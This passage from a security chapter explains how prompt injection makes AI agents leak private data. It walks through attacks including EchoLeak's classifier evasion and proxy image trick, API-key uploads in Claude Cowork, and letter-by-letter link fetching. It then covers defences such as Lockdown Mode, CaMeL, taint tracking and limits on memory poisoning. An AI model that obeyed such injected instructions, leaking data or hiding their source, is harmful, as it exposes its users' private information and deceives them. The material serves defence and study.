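Another control limits who may compose a web address, so that an injected instruction can't make the agent add the reset link to one. For this reason, Anthropic did not let Claude construct addresses when it released a web-fetching tool for developers in September 2025, as Willison reports in *Claude API*. Anthropic still recommended the tool only for trusted environments or non-sensitive data, and later events justified its caution.

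An agent can leak data without making a web request itself. Chat applications usually let the model write in *Markdown*, a simple formatting notation, and display the result, including any images. The user's browser fetches each image from whatever address the model wrote, which sends any data in that address to the site's owner, as in ForcedLeak. A developer can prevent this by displaying no images, or only those from permitted sites.

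A link leaks data only if the user clicks it, but attackers can make it look ordinary. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a phishing email made the assistant collect information from the inbox and add it to a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a leak in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by not displaying links at all. This is reliable but makes it harder for users to check where an answer came from.

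Drafts and previews protect the user only if displaying them doesn't contact an outside server. hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026) summarises an attack that PromptArmor demonstrated on the assistant in Notion, an application for shared notes and documents. Hidden instructions in a CV caused the assistant to add an image to a page about job applicants and put the page's text in the image's address. Notion asked the user whether to trust the address, but the browser had already requested the image, so refusing could not stop the text from being sent.

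### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, combines several of these controls. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. The mode is meant to stop the last step of a data theft, when the data leaves. OpenAI states in its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, that the mode does not keep injections out of the text ChatGPT reads.

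With the mode on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of the live ones. When an agent opens a live page, the site's owner can see which address it requested. Reading a stored copy sends no request outside OpenAI's network. An injected instruction in the copy can still influence the model, but the attacker's server receives nothing.

ChatGPT also stops retrieving images from the web and may not display images in ordinary answers. It can't download files for analysis, and users can't give network access to code it writes in Canvas, its editing window. OpenAI switches off deep research, which compiles reports from many web pages, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites. On personal accounts, OpenAI also blocks live access to connected services, and changes to them, where either conflicts with these protections. Users can still upload files and generate images,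 and ChatGPT keeps its memory of earlier chats.

These restrictions make the chatbot less useful. Search results may be missing or out of date, and shopping agents and the personal finance feature stop working. The chatbot can still read private documents but can do very little with them. OpenAI designed the mode for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users do not need it. A user can turn the mode off for one chat, and someone who needs today's price for a flight will probably do so. That is safe enough if the chat has no access to anything private, but the user has to remember to check.

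Willison welcomed the mode because its limits are deterministic and do not depend on an AI system that an attacker could fool. He also pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents all data leaks. It says data could still escape through apps that remain enabled, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, so programmers have to restrict that separately. In company-managed workspaces, it does not automatically disable every connected app, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

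OpenAI advises those administrators to consider who could see the result of each action. Even a trusted app should write only if the administrator can confirm that an attacker would not see the effect. The GitHub connector that published private information in a pull request would have failed this test because the repository was public. OpenAI considers reading through a trusted app less risky because it changes nothing an attacker could observe, but the app can still supply private data for a leak elsewhere.

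Companies depend on such settings because they can't always block the traffic themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's deep research feature when it had access to Gmail and the web. Hidden instructions in an email got the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a URL containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. The demonstration is not evidence that anyone used the attack on real victims.

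### Five leaks through channels that stayed open

Researchers published the five attacks in the table between June 2025 and July 2026. In at least four of them, the vendor had already restricted outward traffic, and the data left by a route the restriction allowed. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* covers the four most recent. The information about the Claude Cowork fix comes from dyb's *The Read-Only Lie*, a personal essay written with help from an AI model, which cites no source for it.

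| Product | What the vendor had restricted | Channel that remained | Reported fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak, June 2025) | outside links in answers, images from unlisted domains | a Teams service on a listed domain that fetched other addresses | change on Microsoft's servers |
| Notion 3.0 (September 2025) | no reported limit on the addresses its search tool accepted | web addresses entered as searches | better detection of injected text |
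| Claude Cowork (January 2026) | traffic to unlisted domains | uploads to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own domain | tighter permissions, according to dyb |
| Copilot Cowork (May 2026) | unapproved mail, except to the user | images in messages to the user's own inbox | Willison gives none |
| Claude's web_fetch (July 2026) | addresses that the model composed | links on pages it had already fetched | Claude no longer follows those links |

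### How EchoLeak got data out of Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and Teams chats and adding relevant passages to the model's context, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Only employees can use Copilot, but outsiders can get text into its context by emailing them. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that an attacker could get private data out with one email. The employee did not have to click on anything (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

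The email first had to reach the model. A search system of this kind can split a long text into pieces and retrieve those closest in topic to the question. The researchers therefore wrote a long email that repeated the same instructions under headings on ordinary office subjects, such as staff leave, so that many different questions would bring a copy into the model's context. Microsoft also had a classifier to catch injected instructions. The researchers worded theirs as a request to the email's recipient and never mentioned an AI assistant, and the classifier did not catch them.

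When an employee asked Copilot about leave, the model's context contained the attacker's instructions alongside the company's documents. The model picked out the most sensitive information it could find and wrote it into a web address. Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack had to put the address in Copilot's answer. Microsoft had also made Copilot remove links to outside sites from its answers. But Markdown has several ways to write a link, and the filter missed one that puts the address on a separate line.

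The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers tried an image, which the browser loads automatically. This time the content security policy blocked the attempt, because it allowed images from only about 30 sources, mostly Microsoft's own domains.

The researchers then looked for a service on the permitted domains that would forward a request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. Another, in Teams, required nothing from the employee. The browser requested the image from the Teams service, which then requested it from the attacker's server, with the stolen information in the address of that second request. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen at most a broken image. A further instruction told Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer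 did not reveal where the problem came from.

The browser contacted only domains on the allowlist, but Microsoft had approved every service on the Teams domain, including one that would contact any address it was given. Before adding a domain to an allowlist, a developer therefore has to check whether any service on it forwards requests. Copilot had C because the browser that displayed its answers also acted on them, though a developer could easily have missed this because Copilot itself could only answer questions.

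In May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot has begun to strip images and the unusual links from incoming outside content. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Although Aim Labs developed a product to prevent such leaks and Ravia gives no success rate, Microsoft's response leaves little doubt that the route worked.

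### A permitted service with the wrong recipient

The Notion attack was simpler because the search tool, which people would expect only to look things up, accepted web addresses as well as search terms. Abi Raghuram, whose work Willison describes in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, hid white text in a PDF. When a user asked Notion's agent to summarise the file, the agent collected clients' names and revenue figures, joined them into one string and passed an address containing the string to the search tool, which sent the data outside the company.

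Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses, which would have closed this route. Notion announced improved detection of injected text, according to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after data leak*. Detection makes the attack less likely to work, but an attack it misses can still send data out by the same route. Administrators can also require permission before an agent visits a website, or turn off web search. Turning it off is more reliable for a company that keeps confidential client records in Notion.

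Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent for office tasks, had an allowlist of network destinations by default. The list included Anthropic's *API*, the interface through which other programs use its models and store files. A program identifies its account to the API with a secret key. PromptArmor put a key for an attacker's account into the injected instructions, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. The allowlist did not block the upload because the traffic went to Anthropic, and the attacker could then download the files.

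Johann Rehberger had reported the same route in October 2025, before Cowork existed. His *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red, describes how an injected instruction could get Claude to save a recent chat as a file and upload it with an attacker's key. Anthropic at first rejected the report and later corrected itself. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes another attack that used Anthropic's file storage, in a Claude session with no connected tools. To close this route, software has to check the account as well as the domain, for example by refusing any key but the user's own.

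Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without asking permission. These messages stayed in the user's account, but they could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened a message, the images' addresses carried data to the attacker. The agent could also obtain links from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, that let anyone download a file without logging in, so a short image address could give the attacker a whole document. The mail assistant's drafts folder would have the same weakness if the mail program loads images when it displays a draft.

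### Spelling out a name with links

Ayush Paul's attack on Claude used a gap in Anthropic's rules for web_fetch, the tool Claude uses to open web pages. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched, which Claude needs to do to read a site with several pages. The attack did not require a forwarding service or an address that the model had composed.

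Paul built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. When Claude opened it, his server recognised Claude from the name that a program sends with each request, and returned a page hidden from ordinary visitors. The page claimed that an assistant had to spell out its user's name by following a link for each letter. Claude took the name from its memory of earlier chats and followed the link for the first letter, then found another set of links for the second. The server logged each request, so its log eventually contained the whole name. Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) adds that the user saw only a harmless summary of the site.

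Paul's server supplied every address in advance, so a check for addresses composed by the model would have found nothing wrong. The private data was in Claude's choices. A *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among $m$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 m$ bits. For one letter of the alphabet, this gives

$$\log_2 26 \approx 4.7 \text{ bits}.$$

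An eight-letter name takes eight choices, and so eight fetches after the one that opens the site. Together, these fetches can carry $8 \times 4.7 \approx 37.6$ bits, enough to distinguish $26^8$ (about 209 billion) combinations of letters.

The more links the attacker puts on each page, the fewer fetches it takes to reveal the name. The same name would take 38 fetches with two links on each page, and four with 676 links, one for each pair of letters. A limit on fetches therefore reduces the loss without preventing it. In Willison's example of the developers' version of the tool, the limit is five. If the first fetch opens the attacker's site, the other four can reveal four letters with single-letter links, or all eight with links for pairs.

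Paul's own version had 27 links on each page because it included a hyphen. dyb estimates that leaking the user's name, employer and home city took about 30 fetches, which carried 143 bits. Claude had worked out the city from the name of a school programming event, although Paul had never told it. Deleting an address from the assistant's memory may therefore not be enough to keep it secret.

Tencent rebuilt the attack on a test agent and expanded the choices to cover 37 different characters so that the attack could steal access keys. Each fetch leaks one character, so a 40-character key would take 40 fetches. Tencent deliberately gave the agent weak controls, so the test shows that the channel can carry other secrets, but not how often a well-protected product would leak them.

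Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and paid Paul no reward. It stopped web_fetch from following links on the pages it fetches, so Claude can no longer browse freely through a site. dyb proposes allowing links only on domains that the user names in the conversation. That would keep the tool more useful, but it would not protect a user who asks about the attacker's own site. dyb also suggests watching for a series of requests whose addresses grow one character at a time, but an attacker who knows about the detector can use random-looking addresses instead.

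Security researchers call a route like this a *covert channel*, one that carries information although nobody designed it to. The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the problem in 1973. A covert channel exists whenever an outsider can observe a choice that depends on private data, such as when the agent sends a request or how many it sends. Even after Anthropic's fix, an attacker with several pages in the same search results could learn something by seeing which one Claude opens, though this would be much harder to arrange.

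The mail assistant could leak data in the same way if it had a tool to answer calendar invitations. The organiser learns one bit from each acceptance or refusal. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, and 14 answers can distinguish 16,384 ($2^{14}$), so an attacker could learn the code from 14 invitations without receiving any text. The office worker would probably notice 14 strange invitations, but a developer who checked only the text of outgoing messages would miss the leak.

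Lockdown Mode's stored pages prevent Paul's attack more thoroughly than a rule about links does. Claude could have followed any number of links in the stored copies without sending Paul's server a request to log.

### When the answer is the harm

An agent that can't take outward actions still gives its user an answer, and some attackers only want to change that answer. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden prompts in research papers from 14 academic institutions in eight countries. The prompts told AI tools to give the papers good reviews. Such an attack needs no private data or web request, because the attacker only wants an undeserved good review.

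In the Hacker News thread *New prompt injection papers*, Willison reported trying some of these papers on the leading models of the time, which detected the hidden text and did not follow it. Another participant, behnamoh, had found that such injections work on models without a separate reasoning stage, while GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting easily ignored them. These were informal tests, and a reviewer may well use an older or cheaper model. The machine learning conference ICML treats such a hidden prompt as scientific misconduct, although in 2025 it also forbade its reviewers to write their reviews with language models.

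A paper can also mislead an AI reviewer without containing any instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* gives the example of a paper containing the claim that leading experts consider it the best in its field. The claim contains no information about the quality of the research, but it may still lead the model to give the paper a higher score. A filter that looks for commands is unlikely to catch it.

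The paper calls the missing protection *judgment integrity*. Let $q$ be the user's request, $d$ the material that the agent has to assess, and $J(q,d)$ its decision, such as a review score. Let $\delta$ be added text that does not change the correct answer. Judgment integrity requires

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d),$$

where $d \oplus \delta$ is the material with the extra text included. The agent should give the paper the same score with the boast as without it.

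This definition is useful for testing, because a developer can add a boast to a paper and see whether the score changes. Models often give slightly different scores for the same text, so the developer would have to compare averages over several runs. The property is much harder to enforce in daily use, when nobody knows which sentences an attacker has added. Deciding what is irrelevant can also require the judgement that the agent is supposed to provide. If the office worker asks the agent to compare packaging suppliers, a sentence about satisfied customers may be empty advertising or good evidence of reliable delivery.

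Controls on an agent's actions do not protect its judgment from injected text. According to *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, even CaMeL, Google DeepMind's design for tracking data outside the model, does not provide judgment integrity. CaMeL can stop untrusted text from deciding which tools the agent calls, but it can't stop that text from making a bad paper seem good to the agent. Filters that remove injected instructions help in some cases, but they are not guaranteed to find every instruction.

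The mail assistant's developer can at least prevent an injection from hiding its source, as the EchoLeak injection did. The surrounding program can record which messages it puts into the context and list them below every summary, whatever the model writes. If a summary gives new bank details for a supplier, the office worker can see that a stranger's message was among the sources. She still has to call the supplier on a number she already has before she pays.

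## Dividing the work between separate contexts

A mail assistant that can't take outward actions can tell the office worker which file Bob wants, but she has to send it herself. The assistant needs all three capabilities to do the whole job, because it must read Bob's message, open her private files and send one of them out. Meta's rule applies to the capabilities within one session, so a developer can split such a job between several contexts, none of which has all three. The contexts still have to pass information to each other, and that information can include hostile text.

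### Browsing first, then opening private files

The simplest way to divide the work is by time. *Agents Rule of Two* allows a one-way switch from browsing to internal systems. Suppose the office worker wants to compare five packaging suppliers with the price list her company has negotiated. The agent visits the suppliers' sites, fills in their enquiry forms and notes the prices. The surrounding program then removes the web tool, closes the browser and blocks all network traffic from the agent's machine before it opens the price list. An injection from one of the sites is still in the context and could make the agent misreport a price, but the agent cannot send the price list out.

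Because the switch can't be reversed, the agent can't return to the web to check a delivery time. The office worker would have to start a new session, without the price list.

Blocking all of the machine's network traffic is safer than removing only the web tool. While the agent could still communicate, an injection might have made it start a script that waits for new files and uploads them. That script would keep running after the model lost the tool.

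This method suits tasks that end with a report to the user. It doesn't help with Bob's file, because the outward action comes last, after the agent has read Bob's message and opened the private files.

### A planner that never reads the mail

In April 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, an approach he called the *Dual LLM pattern*. The *privileged* model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees text from outside. The *quarantined* model reads outside text but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how ordinary software connects them. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the software stores the summary under a name such as `$email-summary-1` and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model can then output an instruction to display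 `$email-summary-1`, and the software fills in the text on the user's screen.

This would have stopped the theft of the reset link. The stranger's hidden paragraph would have reached only the quarantined model, which can't search the inbox. The worst result would have been an odd summary of the stranger's message.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a flaw in the design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return his own address instead. The software then carries out the plan as written and sends the document to the attacker.

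### How CaMeL checks each value

The same researchers designed CaMeL to close this gap. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before anyone's mail or files have been opened. A specially written *interpreter*, software that runs a program step by step, then executes it and records where every value came from. For the request "Send Bob the file he asked for in his last mail", the program might look like this:

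```
bob  = find_contact("Bob")
mail = get_last_email(sender=bob)
name = ask_quarantined_model("Which file does the sender want?", mail)
file = open_file(name)
send_mail(recipient=bob, attachment=file)
```

The third line calls the quarantined model, which must answer in a format the program specifies, such as a single file name. The privileged model doesn't receive the answer. The interpreter keeps a record like the following.

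| Value | Source | Who could have influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| `bob` | the user's contact list | the user |
| `mail` | the inbox | whoever wrote the message |
| `name` | the quarantined model's reading of `mail` | whoever wrote the message |
| `file` | the user's files, selected by `name` | the file's authors, and whoever wrote the message |

Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the security policy for sending mail. In Willison's example, the policy requires a trusted recipient. Bob's address passes because it comes from the user's contact list. An address taken from the message would have counted as untrusted, and the interpreter would have had to ask the user for approval.

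A policy can also require that the recipient has permission to read the attachment. Suppose Bob's message contains a hidden instruction to name the salary spreadsheet. The quarantined model may return that name, and the interpreter will open the file but won't send it to Bob, because he is not on the list of people allowed to read it.

This way of labelling data is *taint tracking*, a form of *information-flow control*. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the rules. Each value $x$ has a label $\ell_x$, such as trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$). A value $z$ computed from $x$ and $y$ gets

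$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y,$$

where $\sqcup$ means the more restrictive of the two labels, so $T \sqcup U = U$. Privacy labels combine in the same way. If Bob and Anna may read one file and only Bob may read another, a summary of both files may go only to Bob. The software allows a tool call if no label on the call or its details is more restrictive than the tool's policy permits.

In Meta's terms, the untrusted label marks the results of A, the privacy label marks those of B, and the policies govern C. Meta's rule applies to a whole session, whereas CaMeL applies a similar test to each action. The assistant can therefore use all three capabilities in one task, as long as no single action combines them in a way the policies forbid. However, somebody has to write and maintain those policies, and Willison is "deeply nervous" about any system that requires its users to do this.

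### What the checks cost

*AgentDojo* is a widely used set of tests for agents under attack. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), it contains 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings, and 35 goals for an attacker. Each attack test pairs a task with an attacker's goal from the same setting and plants the attacker's instructions in text that a tool returns. The test measures whether the agent completed the task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

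CaMeL is usually quoted as solving 77% of tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests by other researchers were much less favourable. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but solved only 29 of 97 tasks when not under attack. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, solved 59 and let through 4 attacks.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL solved the task in 18 of 48 runs with each of two models and blocked every attack in the runs that finished. With the policies off, it solved the task in about twice as many runs but let a few attacks through. Both groups compared CaMeL with their own systems, and the *SecureClaw* team had to adapt the software to its tests, so these results don't settle how well CaMeL could do with careful configuration.

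The privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so the program is likely to fail if the tool's description doesn't specify the output's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool in their tests, which they consider a modest, one-time task for a developer. They also found that using CaMeL without data policies lowered the success rate less for stronger models. On 112 professional tasks from AssetOpsBench, the rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

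Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons overstate how much the policies reduce an agent's usefulness. The tests count a task as failed if the policies block one of its actions, but they let the undefended agent do anything. A real undefended product would ask the user before taking many of those actions. A fairer comparison would allow both agents the same number of approval requests. This argument is good for an agent that someone is supervising, but weaker for one that has to run unattended.

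### Six designs and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that anyone can build a reliably safe general-purpose agent with current language models. They instead propose narrower agents, designed so that untrusted text cannot trigger any harmful action after an agent reads it. Their six patterns achieve this to different degrees.

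| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | using what a tool returns | nothing through tool results |
| Plan, then execute | the model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | changing the plan after reading | alter the contents of a planned email |
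| Map-reduce | a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | free discussion of the documents together | get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | a planner handles outside text only by name | planning from the text itself | change an extracted value |
| Code, then execute | the planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | tasks it can't program in advance | alter values and text within the program |
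| Context minimisation | the software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | details of the request that the answer may need | act through any text that remains |

The last pattern defends against attacks in the user's own message. For example, a customer might try to persuade a car dealer's chatbot to offer an enormous discount. The model turns the customer's message into a database query, and the software then deletes the message from the context. When the model writes its reply, the context contains the dealer's real offers but not the customer's instructions.

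A developer could use map-reduce for the office worker's daily mail summary. A separate quarantined model reads each unread message and returns a short summary and any proposed meeting time. Ordinary software lists the summaries and compares the times with her calendar. The stranger's hidden paragraph can spoil the summary of his own message, but it can't affect the summary of the colleague's message, and the model that reads it can't search the inbox. The assistant would be worse at noticing that two messages concern the same delivery, because no model sees both.

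This design is stronger when the restricted answers can contain less, because a sentence can carry an instruction, while a yes or a number is safe. The paper suggests that a coding agent could read unfamiliar documentation through a quarantined model that returns only a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, wondered whether even that limit was too loose. An attacker might name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, referring to a command that deletes files, and the agent might act on it.

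### Gaps in the labels

Taint tracking protects data only if the software never loses a label, which is hard to ensure. Garby and colleagues found two ways to leak secrets past CaMeL's checks. Suppose a program starts with a public value, `rich = True`, and changes it to `False` if the customer's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks `rich` as secret only when that second assignment runs. If the balance is high, the assignment never runs, so `rich` stays public even though its value reveals that the customer has a lot of money. The policy then lets the program send an email that depends on `rich`.

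The other leak comes from retries. CaMeL runs a program again after an error, and whether a policy blocked the previous attempt can reveal one bit of a secret. Repeated attempts can reveal the rest, much as Ayush Paul's website obtained a name one letter at a time. Both leaks are harder to use than an ordinary injection because they require a hostile program, and the privileged model writes the program without reading outside text. But the user could still paste hostile text into the request.

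Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language, LLMbda, to rule out such mistakes. They used a proof checker to verify that, roughly speaking, changing a secret can't change the probability of anything an outsider sees, leaving aside whether the program finishes. The guarantee covers programs that a model writes while the agent is running, but it still depends on the developer labelling the data correctly and placing the checks on the right tools.

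In tests with three models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent built in this language solved about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Much of this resistance to attacks came from separating planning from reading. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the program for the user's task lacked a tool call that the attacker needed, so the attack would normally have failed even without labels.

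*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* moves the checks to before the program runs. The agent writes its actions in Scala, a programming language whose compiler can track which parts of a program use files, the network or other outside resources. Private data arrives in a sealed container. The agent's code may process the contents only with functions that can't use those resources, so a program that would put a password into a web request doesn't compile. If the agent prints the container, the user sees the text, but the model receives only a row of asterisks.

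In the paper's tests, each of two models faced 120 injection attempts and 11 direct requests for secrets. Neither model revealed a secret with the sealed container. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Ten of these 13 leaks came from direct requests, so the tests give more evidence about users who ask for secrets than about injections. The agents remained useful, doing slightly better than with ordinary tool calls on simulated customer-service tasks and slightly worse on a set of programming problems. The compiler's guarantee doesn't cover leaks through timing or anything done by outside commands that the agent starts, so the developer may still need a sandbox.

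### Correct programs with the wrong values

Even perfect labels leave the attacker some influence. Suppose Bob's message names an old draft of a contract that he has permission to read, though the office worker meant to send him the final version. Every check passes and Bob gets the wrong file. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient or add another email, but it can rewrite the whole message, for example to say that the user has cancelled a meeting with an important customer.

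Untrusted text can also affect which of its existing actions a program takes. If the program pays an invoice immediately when the supplier's message is urgent and otherwise waits for the due date, the supplier can get paid early by writing "urgent". Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering*. They don't count it as a hijacking, because the attacker can't add a new action to the program. It can still cost money, so a developer has to check that every branch would be acceptable if an attacker chose it.

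Zheng and colleagues try to limit such influence by specifying which source may fill each part of an action. Their software issues a temporary permission for a particular action, which can expire after one use, and requires a destination to match something the user wrote. The software wrongly accepted none of 3,746 security-related events replayed from four sets of tests. But the text of an email or report often has to come from the material the agent reads, so an attacker can still influence it.

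### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Some requests don't contain enough information for a plan. If the office worker asks her assistant to do whatever her manager wants in his latest email, the privileged model can't work out from her request whether to book a room or cancel an order. Either the model has to read the email, or the email's contents have to determine the actions.

One AgentDojo task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's privileged model handled this task by writing a loop that could run any of its tools according to the file's contents. The loop followed the rule that outside text must not change the program, but it gave the file's author control of every tool. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off.

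Other systems let the planner read untrusted text but then restrict its actions. FIDES, an information-flow system from Microsoft, normally hides untrusted text behind variable names, as the Dual LLM pattern does. The agent can choose to open a piece of hidden text when the task requires it. Doing so irreversibly makes its whole context untrusted, and the system's policies then block many of the actions it could take before.

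Kolluri and colleagues built the agent Prudentia on top of FIDES. They tell the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, for example by putting off reading a suspicious document until it has finished the actions that need a trusted context. Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* a text, which means declaring it trusted. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions overall.

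Whoever endorses data takes on the risk that it is malicious. In both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent, the task was to read a text file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file with his own payment request. The agent's program, written before anyone opened the file, declared its contents trusted, so the agent paid the attacker. Without endorsement, the software would have blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked an honest bill, because the labels show where a request came from, not whether the office worker owes the money.

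### When one agent instructs another

Many products divide work between several agents, for example one that searches a database and one that sends messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that such a system can be unsafe even if each agent has its own CaMeL.

They built a system from three such agents, all using GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent received the request "Send a summary of all job applicant info to Julie on Slack." It got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent, which could send Slack messages and emails. The researchers had hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent correctly kept the data from their privileged models. But the coordinating agent's program inserted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie, and the notification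 agent treated the whole sentence as a request from its user. Its privileged model read the hidden instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

The researchers call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction as it passes between agents. They had switched off CaMeL's data policies, but a policy based on labels might not have helped, since the notification agent's interpreter had no record that the attacker's address came from the database.

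Their solution is to send instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's privileged model gets a sentence such as "Send the provided content to the recipient", while the name and the summary arrive as hidden values with labels attached. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attack tests for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the new method. GPT-4.1 was the weakest undefended model, at 36.1%, while none of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence. The researchers warn that attackers who adapt their methods might do better against it. The attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent all used the same gap, so an attacker who knew about it could target it.

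### Memory and the next session

A new session starts with a fresh context, but saved notes can carry hostile text into it, as in the attack on OpenClaw's memory files. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, call planting such text *memory poisoning* and measure how often it works.

Text can get into an agent's memory in several ways. The agent may obey a direct instruction to remember something, or save whatever seems important under a general rule in its system prompt. When its context fills up, it may store a summary of the session. Some agents also turn a finished task into a procedure for future use. The attacker's text doesn't have to look like a command. In one of the paper's examples, a network guide says that people normally have to re-enter their passwords at a certain web address to stay connected. An agent might save this as a useful fact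 and later send its user to the attacker's site.

Dash and colleagues prepared 3,240 test cases for two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. In each case the agent did an ordinary task using material that contained hostile text. After the session, a separate model checked whether the attacker's instruction was in the agent's memory. If it was, the researchers started a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent followed the instruction. The table gives the share of attempts that got into memory and the share that worked from start to finish, which is the first rate multiplied by the success rate in the later session.

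| Planted text | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and followed | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored and followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a direct instruction to remember something | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| an instruction that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| a claim repeated until it enters the session summary | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
| a false fact that seems worth saving | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
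| an invented record of a successful task | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| a harmful step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 36% |

Hermes did worse partly because it saves more to memory. It also puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw checks its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The features that help Hermes remember its user's preferences also help an attacker. The researchers tested only one model, and in the email, Slack and web tests they gave the hostile text to the agent directly, labelled as outside data. The rates could be quite different in a real product, but the large gap between the two agents suggests that memory design matters a lot.

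Filters offered limited protection. The best of four existing detectors caught about 68% of the attacks, with few false alarms. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable commands or triggers, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information.

Saved notes therefore count as untrusted input, as jFriedensreich argued about files in the debate over Meta's rule. If the mail assistant takes notes on strangers' messages in the morning, an afternoon session that loads those notes has capability A in addition to any access to private files and outgoing mail.

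Dash and colleagues recommend setting precise rules about what an agent may save and recording the origin of every memory entry, so that software can quarantine entries from untrusted sources. For the mail assistant, each note would carry the most restrictive label of anything in the context when the assistant wrote it. But the assistant reads strangers' mail almost every day, so nearly all its notes would soon be untrusted, and a session that needed B and C could load hardly any of them.

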